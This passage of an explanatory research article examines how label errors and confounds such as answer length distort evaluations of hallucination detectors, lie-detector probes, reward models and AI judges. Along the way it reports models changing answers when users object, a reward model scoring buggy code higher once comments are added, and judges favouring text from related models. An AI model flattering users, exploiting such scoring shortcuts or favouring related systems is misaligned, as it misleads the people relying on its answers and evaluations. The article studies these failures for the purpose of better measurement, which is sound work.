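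They also found that, in 14,375 answers from eight models to people describing personal conflicts, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the prompt. But in the training runs, the penalty had no clear effect on how often models changed their answers when a user objected, so a correlation between two features can show where substitution might occur but can't establish whether it will.

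## What if the test labels share the detector's flaw?

A test score depends on the test labels as well as the detector. Many developers have no gold labels, so they test on labels from the process that produced their training data, or from one with similar biases. If that process errs in the same direction as the detector, the test counts some of the detector's mistakes as correct.

A detector can also get a misleadingly high score when every label is correct. If all the wrong answers in a test set are long and all the right ones are short, a detector that only measures length will get a perfect score. The results look the same as when the labels are flawed, but better labels wouldn't fix this problem. The test set needs different examples, such as short wrong answers and long right ones.

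### How label errors change AUROC

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one (a tie counts as half). Santilli and colleagues worked out how label errors affect this measure for a pair of answers, one recorded as correct and the other as wrong. If both labels are right, the detector ranks the pair correctly as often as its true AUROC implies. If both labels are wrong, a ranking that looks right is a mistake. If only one label is wrong, the two answers have the same true label, and the detector can do no better than chance.

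Let *q*₁ be the share of answers recorded as correct that really are correct, and *q*₀ the share of those recorded as wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's score once the true label is known, the result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

The multiplier depends only on the labeller, so every detector's measured performance moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion. The detectors' ranking stays the same as long as *q*₁ + *q*₀ is more than 1. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) likewise concludes that independent label noise affects all methods equally, given enough data.

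Label errors that correlate with a detector's score can change how the detectors rank. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors on the 1,000 answers in the running example. In the middle column, the labeller makes its 150 mistakes equally often on short and long answers, and in the last column it makes them all on long answers.

| Detector | True labels | Errors at both lengths | Errors on long answers only |
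|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Copies the labeller's flaw | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Content check | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Content check plus length | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Ordinary training on the recorded labels produces the third detector, which gives wrong long answers a score of 60%. It still ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so its true AUROC is 1. But it scores well above the perfect detector when measured against the recorded labels, because it also predicts which wrong answers the labeller might accept.

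The content check is right on 80% of both long and short answers. The last two rows show that adding a point for long answers makes it a worse detector but raises its score on the recorded labels. A detector that favored short answers would score too low on those labels. If it used only length, its AUROC would be 0.34.

Label errors in a detector's favour guarantee it a higher measured AUROC here than unrelated errors would have given. Santilli and colleagues conclude that such errors push the measured AUROC above the true value, but this doesn't hold for the third detector, which scores 0.97 when its true AUROC is 1.

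### When length affects both the score and the label

To see whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four models' answers to questions from four datasets. They scored the same answers with seven automatic labellers, so any change in a method's AUROC came from the labels.

Some of the methods depend on answer length by construction. Negative sequence probability multiplies the probabilities the model gave each token, and treats a low product as a sign of uncertainty. If every token has a probability of 90%, the product is 35% for a 10-token answer and 4% for a 30-token one. ROUGE-L (F1) also penalises long answers, so the method and the labeller can both mark an answer as bad because it is long, whether or not it is true.

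The researchers included two baselines that used only the answer's length, in tokens or in characters. These baselines were competitive with the real methods when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when AI judges supplied the labels. The rankings of negative sequence probability, perplexity (which averages over tokens instead of multiplying) and trained probes also changed considerably.

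On the 450 human-checked answers, the AI judges agreed with the annotators more closely than the other labellers did. The annotators decided only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge, so they wouldn't have caught a mistake in the reference. A variant of ROUGE-L that ignores extra words also avoids the length problem, but a model could exploit it by listing several answers.

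*Addressing Pitfalls* shows that researchers can move a favoured method up the rankings by choosing a labeller that suits it. They have a wide choice, since published studies have used pass marks for overlap metrics anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0. The choice among AI judges may matter less. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that its comparison of methods was stable when a different judge supplied the labels, though this wouldn't reveal an error that all the judges share. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using one model both as the judge and as part of the uncertainty method, since its errors would then affect both the labels and the uncertainty scores.

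### Length and hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested several hallucination detectors on three question-answering datasets, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from GPT-4o mini. The table shows AUROC for Mistral-7B's answers to questions from NQ-Open, one of the datasets.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | AI-judge labels |
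|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers, moved from fourth place to first. The paper reports that perplexity's score fell by 45.9%, but that is the drop divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the drop is 31%. For a Llama model, the changes were smaller, and perplexity's score improved slightly on average.

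Answer length probably explains part of this. Eigenscore and eRank, which analyse the model's internal states, correlated with length at between 0.76 and 0.89. In another experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers raised the AUROC under ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open, although this added no information. But perplexity correlated negatively with length for Mistral, so length doesn't easily explain the largest drop in the table.

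Length was still useful with better labels. Under AI-judge labels, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.77 and 0.73. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Santilli and colleagues, whose length baselines came last under AI judges, because a baseline can rank last and still beat chance. Their models also had to answer in one brief sentence, which left less room for length to vary.

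The link between length and the judge's labels could be real, because a model that makes an early mistake may add further false claims to stay consistent with it. The link could also come partly from the study's decision to count refusals as hallucinations, since a polite refusal may be longer than a short correct answer. Or the judge could be harsher on long answers. People checked 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, and accepted about 26% of those the judge had called hallucinations. That check measured overall agreement, so it can't distinguish between the three explanations.

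Even a strong link between length and the label distorts a comparison only if the detector also responds to length. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align*, one model's hallucination rate on one dataset rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest, but the uncertainty scores showed no recurring dependence on length.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) tests for such a dependence by holding correctness fixed. Its detector uses the model's confidence in the first token of an answer. On PopQA, the detector's correlations with length shrank from between −0.13 and −0.16 to between −0.02 and −0.04 once the researchers accounted for correctness. On TriviaQA, correlations of about −0.18 remained for two of the three models. The test works only if the correctness labels are right. In the running example, a perfect detector's scores are uncorrelated with length, but holding the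 recorded label fixed would produce a correlation of −0.36.

### How a detector can absorb length without using it directly

Detectors can measure an answer's length even when they never receive it. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) studies detectors that use attention, the weights with which a language model's tokens draw on earlier tokens and on themselves. Each token's weights sum to one, so if every token spread its attention evenly, the tenth token's weight on itself would be 1/10 and the hundredth's would be 1/100. The average of these self-weights would be 0.29 in a 10-token text and 0.05 in a 100-token one. A detector based on that average would separate long answers from short ones even if the model processed true and false statements identically.

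Detectors that use the model's hidden states have a similar problem, because some summaries of those states change scale with the number of tokens. Detectors that use output probabilities are less affected by answer length. An average over tokens is fairly stable, but the most uncertain token in a long answer tends to be more uncertain than the one in a short answer.

To control for this, Dahlem and colleagues sort answers into bins of similar length, subtract any remaining linear trend from the scores, and calculate AUROC within each bin. They then take a weighted average:

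AUROC_LC = Σ_*b* *w_b* × AUROC_*b*

The weight *w_b* is the bin's share of all within-bin pairs that contain one hallucinated and one accurate answer. The correction lowered raw scores by up to 0.28. Each reported score is the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so it measures how much signal a feature contains, not how well a detector without labels would perform.

In the running example, comparing only answers of the same length would bring the length-only detector's score back to 0.50. The perfect detector and the one that copies the labeller's flaw would tie at 0.93. But the comparison also discards any real evidence in the length. It also requires hallucinated and other answers to overlap in length, and they overlap very little in HaluEval, a widely used hallucination benchmark. The share of hallucinated answers rises from a few percent in the shortest quarter to about 99% in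 the longest, so Dahlem and colleagues treat their results on HaluEval as the most confounded.

### Correct labels in a confounded test

HaluEval's problem differs from ROUGE-L's. Its question-answering part pairs accurate answers with deliberately hallucinated ones, so the labels follow from how the answers were made. But *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Relabelling would not remove this difference. The benchmark lacks long accurate answers and short hallucinated ones.

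Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface features of an answer: how many negations it contains, whether it opens with one, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and the variety of its vocabulary. Without seeing the question, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval and 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark where word count alone gave 0.710. The flaw also spreads when other benchmarks reuse the data, and 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval.

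TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, has a subtler version of the problem. The classifier's AUROC was 0.715 on TruthfulQA's 790 pairs of true and false answers, and fell to 0.592 without the two negation features. Negation may be legitimate evidence here, because correcting a misconception often means denying it. But it is a poor guide to truth in general, and someone who trains a detector on one part of TruthfulQA and tests it on another wouldn't notice that the detector had learned to rely on negation.

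Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, which left 476 pairs and an AUROC of 0.528. They trained nine classifiers on both the full and the reduced sets, then tested them on 131 new pairs that reversed the usual style. In these pairs, the false answers used hedges and negations, while the true ones were bare assertions. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% when trained on the full set and 45.0% when trained on the reduced set, still below the 50% expected by chance. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly. On another 131 pairs written without instructions about style, none of the nine changed significantly.

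That last test also suggests that the surface features aren't entirely spurious. The six-feature classifier trained on the full TruthfulQA still got about 60% of the naturally written pairs right. A language model wrote those answers too, so the result may reflect how that model phrases true and false statements.

Lie detection is a more extreme case because one feature can predict every label. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 8,916 responses from three language models. Each model answered factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther. A human reviewer checked the labels, but the system prompt (the instructions given to the model) predicts them perfectly, because every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character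 prompt.

To remove this clue, the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt. They then applied several probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In another test, they reversed the usual link between truth and following instructions. For example, they asked for an answer in square brackets, then offered a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

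| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

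The first three are existing probes and look about equally good in the original test. With a shared prompt, two of them fall below chance. The third still performs well, probably because its training prompts never predicted the label. But it fails the instruction test, where it ranks nearly every wrong answer above the correct one.

The bottom row is the researchers' own probe. Its perfect score on the instruction test is expected because its training data included cases where the false answer followed the instructions. The shared-prompt result is stronger evidence because the training data contained no such characters. Other shortcuts probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for specific shortcuts but scored 0.171 with the shared prompt.

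The shared prompt makes the true answer both less likely and less compliant with the instructions, so it reverses some shortcuts while removing another. The labels also depend on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant, even if the character would believe it. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails by that standard but may be measuring something real.

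Labels assigned by construction can also be wrong. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a pipeline that seemed to reveal a dramatic bias in AI judges, but the bias was an artifact of corrupted test texts that no longer matched the conditions they were supposed to represent.

### Judges related to the system they test

AI judges may avoid the length problem of word-overlap metrics, but they can share other biases with the systems they assess. Developers often train a small "student" model on text from a larger one. If the larger model or a related model then judges the student, it may favor text in its own style. The labels would then be wrong, because the judge's verdicts would not match the quality they are meant to measure.

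Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. Let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*. For each student, the leakage score compares the win rate from its own teacher with the average from both judges in the pair:

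[*W*(*i*, *i*) − *A*] / *A*, where *A* = [*W*(*i*, *i*) + *W*(*i*, *j*)] / 2

The final score is the average of this value over the two students. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 62% and the other judge gives that student 38%, the score is 24%.

With Mistral-7B students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Qwen students showed the same pattern. So the effect isn't universal, and the large scores all involve Gemini. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

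| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges in the bottom row were also older and weaker, which may explain some of the decline. The effect also depended on the training method, and was 5.2% when the large models supplied preferences between answers instead of the answers themselves.

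Style seems to be part of the mechanism. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had a similar effect. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy.

The leakage score shows that judges disagree in a predictable direction, but not which judge is wrong. To find out, Li, Sun and colleagues used human votes on pairs where one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output (its "student"). GPT-4 chose its student's answer over the one people preferred more often than it made the reverse mistake, by 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but paraphrasing the answers didn't help.

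Favouritism is hard to measure without human votes, since a judge may rate related models highly because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with gold judgements of the same answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) instead compare judges in *Who Judges Matters*. They had four families of open-weight models judge one another in 9,312 trials, with no model judging its own answers.

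Awuni and colleagues held the answering family fixed and tested whether it did better with its own judge than with the other three. Qwen and Yi had the same advantage, 7.6 percentage points, and the range across the four families was 3.4 to 8.4. The researchers chose this method because the more obvious measure, how much a judge supports its own family compared with the other families, had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall ability. That measure showed a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi. The advantage persisted after they accounted for human preferences on a subset of the answers. It shrank by 61% once they accounted for how predictable each answer was to the judge, which suggests that judges favour text resembling what they would write. The judges also chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

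Other studies disagree about how general the preference is. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found it in GPT and Claude judges, but not in Llama or Mistral judges. In a medical evaluation that ranked eight answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 places higher on average than other judges did. That average includes each judge's own answers, so some of the difference may come from judges preferring their own answers rather than their family's. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores and the average score from unrelated judges, and found no significant preference for any of three families.

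Even a modest preference can matter when systems have similar scores. Awuni and colleagues measured an average advantage of 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in an AlpacaEval top ten.

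## What can decorrelation show when it is used as a test?

Researchers use deconfounding to test detectors as well as to repair them. If they suspect that a detector relies on length, they remove the influence of length from its scores and measure its performance again. They may take a drop in performance as evidence that the detector relied on a shortcut, and stable performance as evidence that it learned something real. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) recommends using adjusted scores only as a diagnostic, reported beside the original score.

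If the shortcut may be in the labels, this test has a problem, because the researcher measures performance against those same recorded labels.

### Two readings of the same data

In the running example, the original detector accepted every answer that was correct or long. Requiring equal acceptance rates produced a detector that accepted only correct answers. Accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on the recorded labels but rose from 75% to 100% on the true ones.

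Someone who has only the dataset can't know about that rise. They have a recorded label for each answer and two kinds of text, type A and type B, which the detector can tell apart. The last two columns of the table give two possible sets of true labels.

| Text | Length | Answers | Recorded as correct | Truly correct, first reading | Truly correct, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
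| B | Long | 250 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| A | Short | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| B | Short | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first reading, the one used so far, every type B answer is wrong and the labeller accepted 150 long ones by mistake. In the second, every recorded label is right. Perhaps type B answers open with a doubtful claim and many of the long ones add the qualification that makes it true, in which case length is real evidence of correctness.

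Training and decorrelation use only the text, the length and the recorded label. These are the same in both readings, so the detectors are too, and recorded accuracy falls from 90% to 85% either way. But in the second reading, true accuracy also falls from 90% to 85%, so decorrelation has made the detector worse.

It is also possible that only some of the 150 disputed labels are wrong. If *k* of them are wrong, the original detector has a true accuracy of (900 − *k*)/1,000 and the decorrelated one has (850 + *k*)/1,000. Decorrelation therefore improves true accuracy if *k* is more than 25. A five-point drop in recorded accuracy could accompany anything from a five-point loss to a 25-point gain in true accuracy.

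Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* that no statistic computed from the texts, the feature and the labels can determine why the feature predicts the label. They add that even with a complete causal graph, someone would still have to decide which causal paths are legitimate. For example, whether length is part of what readers value in a story depends on what the labels are supposed to measure.

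The same limit applies when researchers hold the label fixed instead of removing the feature, as *The First Token Knows* does. An AI judge assigned its labels, and its results would be the same if some of the answers the judge rejected were correct but wordy.

### The linear version

A linear model makes the problem easier to see. Let *L* be an answer's length, *T* its true quality and *Y* its recorded quality:

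*T* = β*L* + *U*

*Y* = *T* + τ*L* + *E*

Here β is the real effect of length, and τ is the labeller's tilt, the amount by which its errors favour longer answers. *U* is everything else that affects quality, and *E* is random labelling error. Assume that neither is related to length. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

*Y* = (β + τ)*L* + *U* + *E*

A regression of the recorded label on length estimates β + τ. More data makes the estimate of this sum more precise but does not separate β from τ.

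In the running example, the dataset records 80% of long answers and 50% of short ones as correct, so β + τ is 0.3. Under the first reading, β is 0 and τ is 0.3. Under the second, β is 0.3 and τ is 0. It is also possible that all 500 long answers are correct and the labeller wrongly rejected 100 of them. In that case β is 0.5 and τ is −0.2, and the labels understate the value of length.

The detector that best fits the recorded labels will give length a coefficient of β + τ, but the right coefficient is β, the real effect. Leaving length in the score causes an error of τ, the tilt, while removing it causes an error of β in the other direction. Removal brings the score closer to the truth only if the tilt is larger in magnitude than the real effect, and a researcher who knows only their sum can't tell whether it is.

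Weon and Kang derive a similar identity for scores instead of labels. In their model, a score *s* depends on the quality *c* that it should measure, on a surface feature *a*, and on noise:

*s* = γ*c* + *ba* + ε

Quality and the feature are both in standard units and have a correlation of ρ. Regressing the score on the feature gives a coefficient of *b* + γρ, where *b* is the score's direct use of the feature and γρ comes from the quality correlated with it. Subtracting the fitted part removes both. In a simulation with ρ = 0.8 and *b* = 0, the score made no direct use of the feature and every label was correct, but subtracting the fitted part still lowered the score's AUROC from 0.973 to 0.748.

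### What a change in the score can establish

The test can show that a score depends on a feature, most convincingly when researchers change only that feature. Weon and Kang did this with 353 programming problems. For each problem, they took a correct solution and a buggy one and made a second version of each by adding comments and documentation, which don't affect what a program does. They ran every version to confirm that the correct ones still passed the problem's tests and the buggy ones still failed.

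Adding comments raised a reward model's score by 0.083 for correct code and 0.154 for buggy code. A correct solution without comments scored higher than a buggy one with them only 50.7% of the time. The researchers then subtracted the part of the score that nine formatting features could predict. The effects of comments fell to −0.041 and 0.035, neither clearly different from zero, and the correct solution now scored higher in 58.6% of the same comparisons. The average advantage of correct code over buggy code hardly changed, because the design paired each correct solution with a buggy one that had almost identical formatting.

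So this reward model did respond to comments, whatever its training labels were like, but the finding is narrow. The researchers applied the same correction to three other styles of comment without refitting it. It overshot for one style, turning an effect of −0.159 into 0.195, reduced the effect for another, and roughly doubled it for the third, from −0.340 to −0.695. Correcting for length alone worsened the original effect on correct code, raising it from 0.083 to 0.620.

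The test can also measure how well a detector can match the recorded labels without the feature. In the running example, it can match 85% of them. This helps someone who wants to know whether a benchmark is easy to pass by measuring length, even if they have no opinion about the labels.

The test can also reveal whether a model's verdicts depend on a feature more strongly than the recorded labels do. In the example, long answers are labelled "correct" 30 percentage points more often than short ones, but the original detector accepts all the long answers and half the short ones, a gap of 50 points. The detector adds the extra 20 points because it gives yes-or-no verdicts, so it always accepts an answer that has a 60% chance of being labelled "correct". If it reported probabilities instead, its gap would also be 30 points. Comparing the gaps can therefore expose a bias that the model has added,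 but it can't show whether the 30-point gap in the labels is justified.

### Why the surviving signal may not be clean

Good performance after decorrelation doesn't show that a detector avoids the shortcut. The probability version of the detector shows why. Suppose a researcher removes the effect of length by subtracting from each answer's score the average score for answers of the same length.

| Answer | Original score | Average for its length | Score after subtraction |
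|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, long | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Type A, short | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Type B, long | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Type B, short | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The new scores average zero for both lengths, so they have no correlation with length. But long type B answers still rank above short type B answers. If the labeller was wrong about the long ones, its mistake is still in the new scores. The AUROC on the recorded labels is 0.97 both before and after the subtraction, because type A still ranks above type B, and long type B above short type B.

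You can also tell from the new scores whether each answer is long or short, since ±0.2 occurs only for long answers and ±0.5 only for short ones. Subtracting an estimate can leave a trace of it in the result, and Weon and Kang found a similar effect in real data. They removed surface clues from a classifier's scores on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. A linear probe could no longer recover the clues from the scores, but a more flexible probe recovered them better than before, and its AUROC rose from 0.581 to 0.827.

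Even complete independence from length wouldn't make the remaining signal trustworthy, because the labeller may have other weaknesses, such as a tendency to accept fluent wrong answers.

### How should a researcher read a drop, no change or a rise?

A drop means that the removed part of the score helped it agree with the recorded labels. The two readings explain why this isn't evidence against the labels or the detector, and it doesn't prove that the detector used the feature either. Weon and Kang tested three AI judges whose scores on code showed no overall dependence on formatting. They then selected solutions so that correct ones increasingly had comments and buggy ones increasingly did not. The judges scored each solution as before and remained about as accurate. But formatting now predicted correctness, so it also predicted the judges' scores, and explained up to 71% of the variation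 in one judge's scores. When formatting and correctness matched perfectly, removing formatting also removed the information about correctness from the scores, which lowered the rate at which the judges preferred correct code by 27 to 33 percentage points.

If performance doesn't change, the detector may not use the feature. The removal may also have been incomplete, or the measure of performance may be insensitive to it, as AUROC was in the table above. A real effect and the labeller's tilt may also cancel out. Suppose 400 of the 500 long answers are correct but the labeller wrongly rejects 150 of them, while 250 of the 500 short answers are correct and it labels all the short answers accurately. With those 150 wrong labels, the dataset records half the answers of each length as correct, so length doesn't predict the label and removing it doesn't reduce performance.

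A rise is more surprising. A detector that fits the recorded labels as well as possible already uses length in whatever way best matches them, so removing length shouldn't help on similar data. If recorded performance improves, the detector was probably using length differently from the way the test labels do. In the linear model, let *g* be the detector's coefficient for length. Removing length reduces the squared error on the recorded labels if

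|*g* − (β + τ)| > |β + τ|

and reduces the squared error on the truth if

|*g* − β| > |β|

One of the two conditions can hold while the other fails. If *g* is 0.5 and the coefficient in the recorded labels is 0.2, removing length looks like an improvement because it reduces the error relative to the recorded labels from 0.3 to 0.2. But if the real effect is 0.4 and the tilt is −0.2, removing length increases the error relative to the real effect from 0.1 to 0.4.

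Weon and Kang produced this kind of reversal in a simulation where removing a feature lowered the true AUROC by 0.191. They corrupted about 20% of the test labels. When the errors were random, removing the feature still appeared to hurt, lowering the measured AUROC by 0.115. When the errors were concentrated on examples where the feature agreed with the true label, removing it appeared to help, raising the measured AUROC by 0.087. They compare these concentrated errors to those of a labeller who relied on the feature. But flipping a label that agrees with the feature makes it disagree, so the simulated labeller was in effect biased against the feature.

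A second simulation had errors that favoured the feature, as in the running example. Removing the feature should have helped. With random errors, the measured effect was a gain of 0.014, but it fell to −0.065 as more of the errors favoured the feature.

Researchers can also create a rise by selecting which examples to test. If they test a score only on examples where length points to the wrong label, any score that moves with length will do badly and will improve when length is removed, even if length is good evidence overall. Weon and Kang measured this on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, using a model that scores how relevant a sentence is to a question. Removing surface features raised the model's AUROC from 0.706 to 0.882 on the examples that a predictor using only those features got wrong, but lowered it from 0.932 to 0.836 across all examples. They saw the same combination of a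 gain on the selected examples and a loss overall in every observational dataset where they reported a gain, and even in the simulation where the score made no direct use of the feature. In that simulation, AUROC on the selected examples rose from 0.903 to 0.987.

### A correlation of −0.95 that pointed to the wrong cause

Some researchers try to reduce social bias in a language model by finding the attention heads responsible and switching them off. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a small model has several hundred. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, audited one such method on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method prompts a model to choose between two social groups, for example by saying whether men or women are more trustworthy. A response that picks a group counts as unfair, and one that declines or hedges counts as fair. The method then scores how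 much each head contributes to each set of responses and selects the heads that score highly only for the unfair set.

Length was an obvious possible confound, because picking a group takes fewer words than declining. Alam compared the same head scores between long and short responses, ignoring the fairness labels. Across heads, the resulting map correlated with the fairness map at −0.950 for Qwen and −0.768 for Llama. In Qwen, nine of the ten heads with the highest fairness scores were also among the ten most strongly associated with short responses.

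Further checks supported the length explanation. Both halves of the data gave similar maps, and shuffling the labels removed the agreement. Scoring only the first 12 tokens of every response made little difference. For Qwen, Alam also weakened the instruction that encouraged the model to take sides, and looked only at responses that gave a direct answer. The correlation among these responses was −0.970, and the two lists of ten heads were identical.

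Alam then broke the link between length and label by asking the same 60 questions with four different prompts. Two came from the original method, one asking for a direct answer and the other for step-by-step reasoning. Of the two new prompts, one asked for a detailed explanation and the other for one short sentence, so the data included long unfair responses and short fair ones. Alam kept the ten selected heads fixed and calculated how their score varied within each prompt.

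| Prompt | Labelled responses | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with the unfair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40 | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | 60 | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | 0.725 |

With all four prompts combined, the correlation with length was −0.758, which again seemed to confirm the length explanation. But most of that correlation came from differences between the prompts. Within the short-sentence prompt, length explained only about 1% of the variation in the head score.

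Alam calls that prompt decisive, which may be too strong. Its responses averaged ten tokens and varied little in length, so an effect of length would have been hard to detect. The comparison between prompts is better evidence. The head score was high for the shortest responses and for the longest, which were the step-by-step ones, but low for the detailed explanations in between. If the score simply fell as length rose, the step-by-step responses would have scored lowest.

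Ruling out length didn't establish that the heads encode bias. The prompt alone explained 64% of the variation in the score, and Alam couldn't tell which property of the prompts was responsible, because their wording and format changed together. Within the short-sentence prompt, the unfair label also matched the presence of a word for one of the groups in 59 of 60 responses, a correlation of 0.95. This was partly because the labelling rule could mark a response as unfair only if it found a group's name. Also, 12 of the 13 fair responses mentioned neither group, since a short refusal can say that a trait doesn't depend on gender without naming men or women. Alam measured this overlap only for the short-sentence prompt, and longer refusals have more room to name the groups.

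Decorrelation can't separate two variables that overlap this closely. Removing the group word from the head score would also remove nearly everything related to the label, causing a large drop whether the heads responded to stereotypes or only to the words "men" and "women". Alam makes the same point about length in the original data, where regressing it out would have removed the contrast the method depends on.

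Switching off one selection of heads in Llama reduced the share of unfair responses by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the responses no longer fitted either label, so the intervention had damaged the model instead of making it fairer. None of the selections that left the model working reduced unfairness.

Finding no improvement means more if the experiment could have detected an effect. Alam checked this by switching off the heads that scored highly only for fair responses. In the main comparison, this changed 21 verdicts across the two models, all from fair to unfair. Random heads from the same layers were a less useful comparison. Qwen's rate of unfair responses ranged from 64% to 100% depending on which ones Alam switched off, compared with 76% for the intact model, so a single random set could have made switching off heads look either helpful or harmful.

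### When is a decorrelated score a lower bound?

Spangher and colleagues use decorrelation more cautiously. They collected 2.8 million texts with evidence of how people judged them, such as upvotes for stories and acceptance decisions for academic papers. To estimate how much of people's preference isn't captured by explicit criteria, they compared a model trained directly on the texts with one that used only written criteria and computer-checkable rules. The model trained on the texts usually predicted preferences better. That advantage could come from taste that people can't put into words, or from shortcuts such as posting time or boilerplate.

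The researchers therefore tried to remove the shortcuts by deleting some from the texts, comparing items that shared others, and regressing the rest out of the models' scores. For upvotes on short stories, removing 70 features lowered the AUROC of the text-trained model from 0.79 to about 0.74. The criteria-based model reached about 0.67, even with an allowance for criteria the researchers hadn't found, so the text-trained model kept some of its advantage.

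Spangher and colleagues treat the reduced score as a lower bound, since longer stories can also be better and regressing out length removes some of that quality too. This is a sensible way to read the drop from 0.79 to 0.74 because it doesn't require deciding how much of the lost performance came from shortcuts. The conclusion is only that at least the remaining ability to predict upvotes doesn't depend on the listed features.

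The bound holds only if the list is complete and the removal works. Removing too much makes the estimate conservative, but missing a shortcut inflates it. A regression can also miss curved relationships, so the researchers check the remaining scores with nonlinear classifiers. They also acknowledge that controlling for a feature changes what the model predicts. After they control for length, it predicts which story people prefer among stories of similar length, rather than which story they prefer overall.

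Whether the bound is safe also depends on what is being predicted. Recorded upvotes are the true labels if the aim is to predict upvotes, but they are only a stand-in if the aim is to identify good stories. In the second case, any error in the upvotes that isn't tied to a listed feature can inflate the remaining score. In the running example, 85% is a safe lower bound on true accuracy in both readings of the table, but not when the labeller also accepts fluent wrong answers. A detector can then match 85% of the recorded labels and only 75% of the true ones.

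Statistical tests played little part in deciding which features went on the list. In a check using jokes, they flagged only six of the 68 features that the researchers had classed as spurious, and none of the 112 classed as genuine. The other 62 spurious features depended on a language model's judgement about whether a feature reflected the quality of the work. The procedure did catch a footnote mark that the researchers had added to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones, but such a mark clearly has no bearing on how funny a joke is. The list for academic papers includes grammatical slips and memorable titles, and reviewers might reasonably disagree about whether those should count.

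### Are several agreeing controls enough?

Any single test can mislead, but several different tests are unlikely to mislead in the same direction if they can fail independently. If one control could go wrong because of a small sample and another because of a poor measure of length, their agreement makes each failure less likely.

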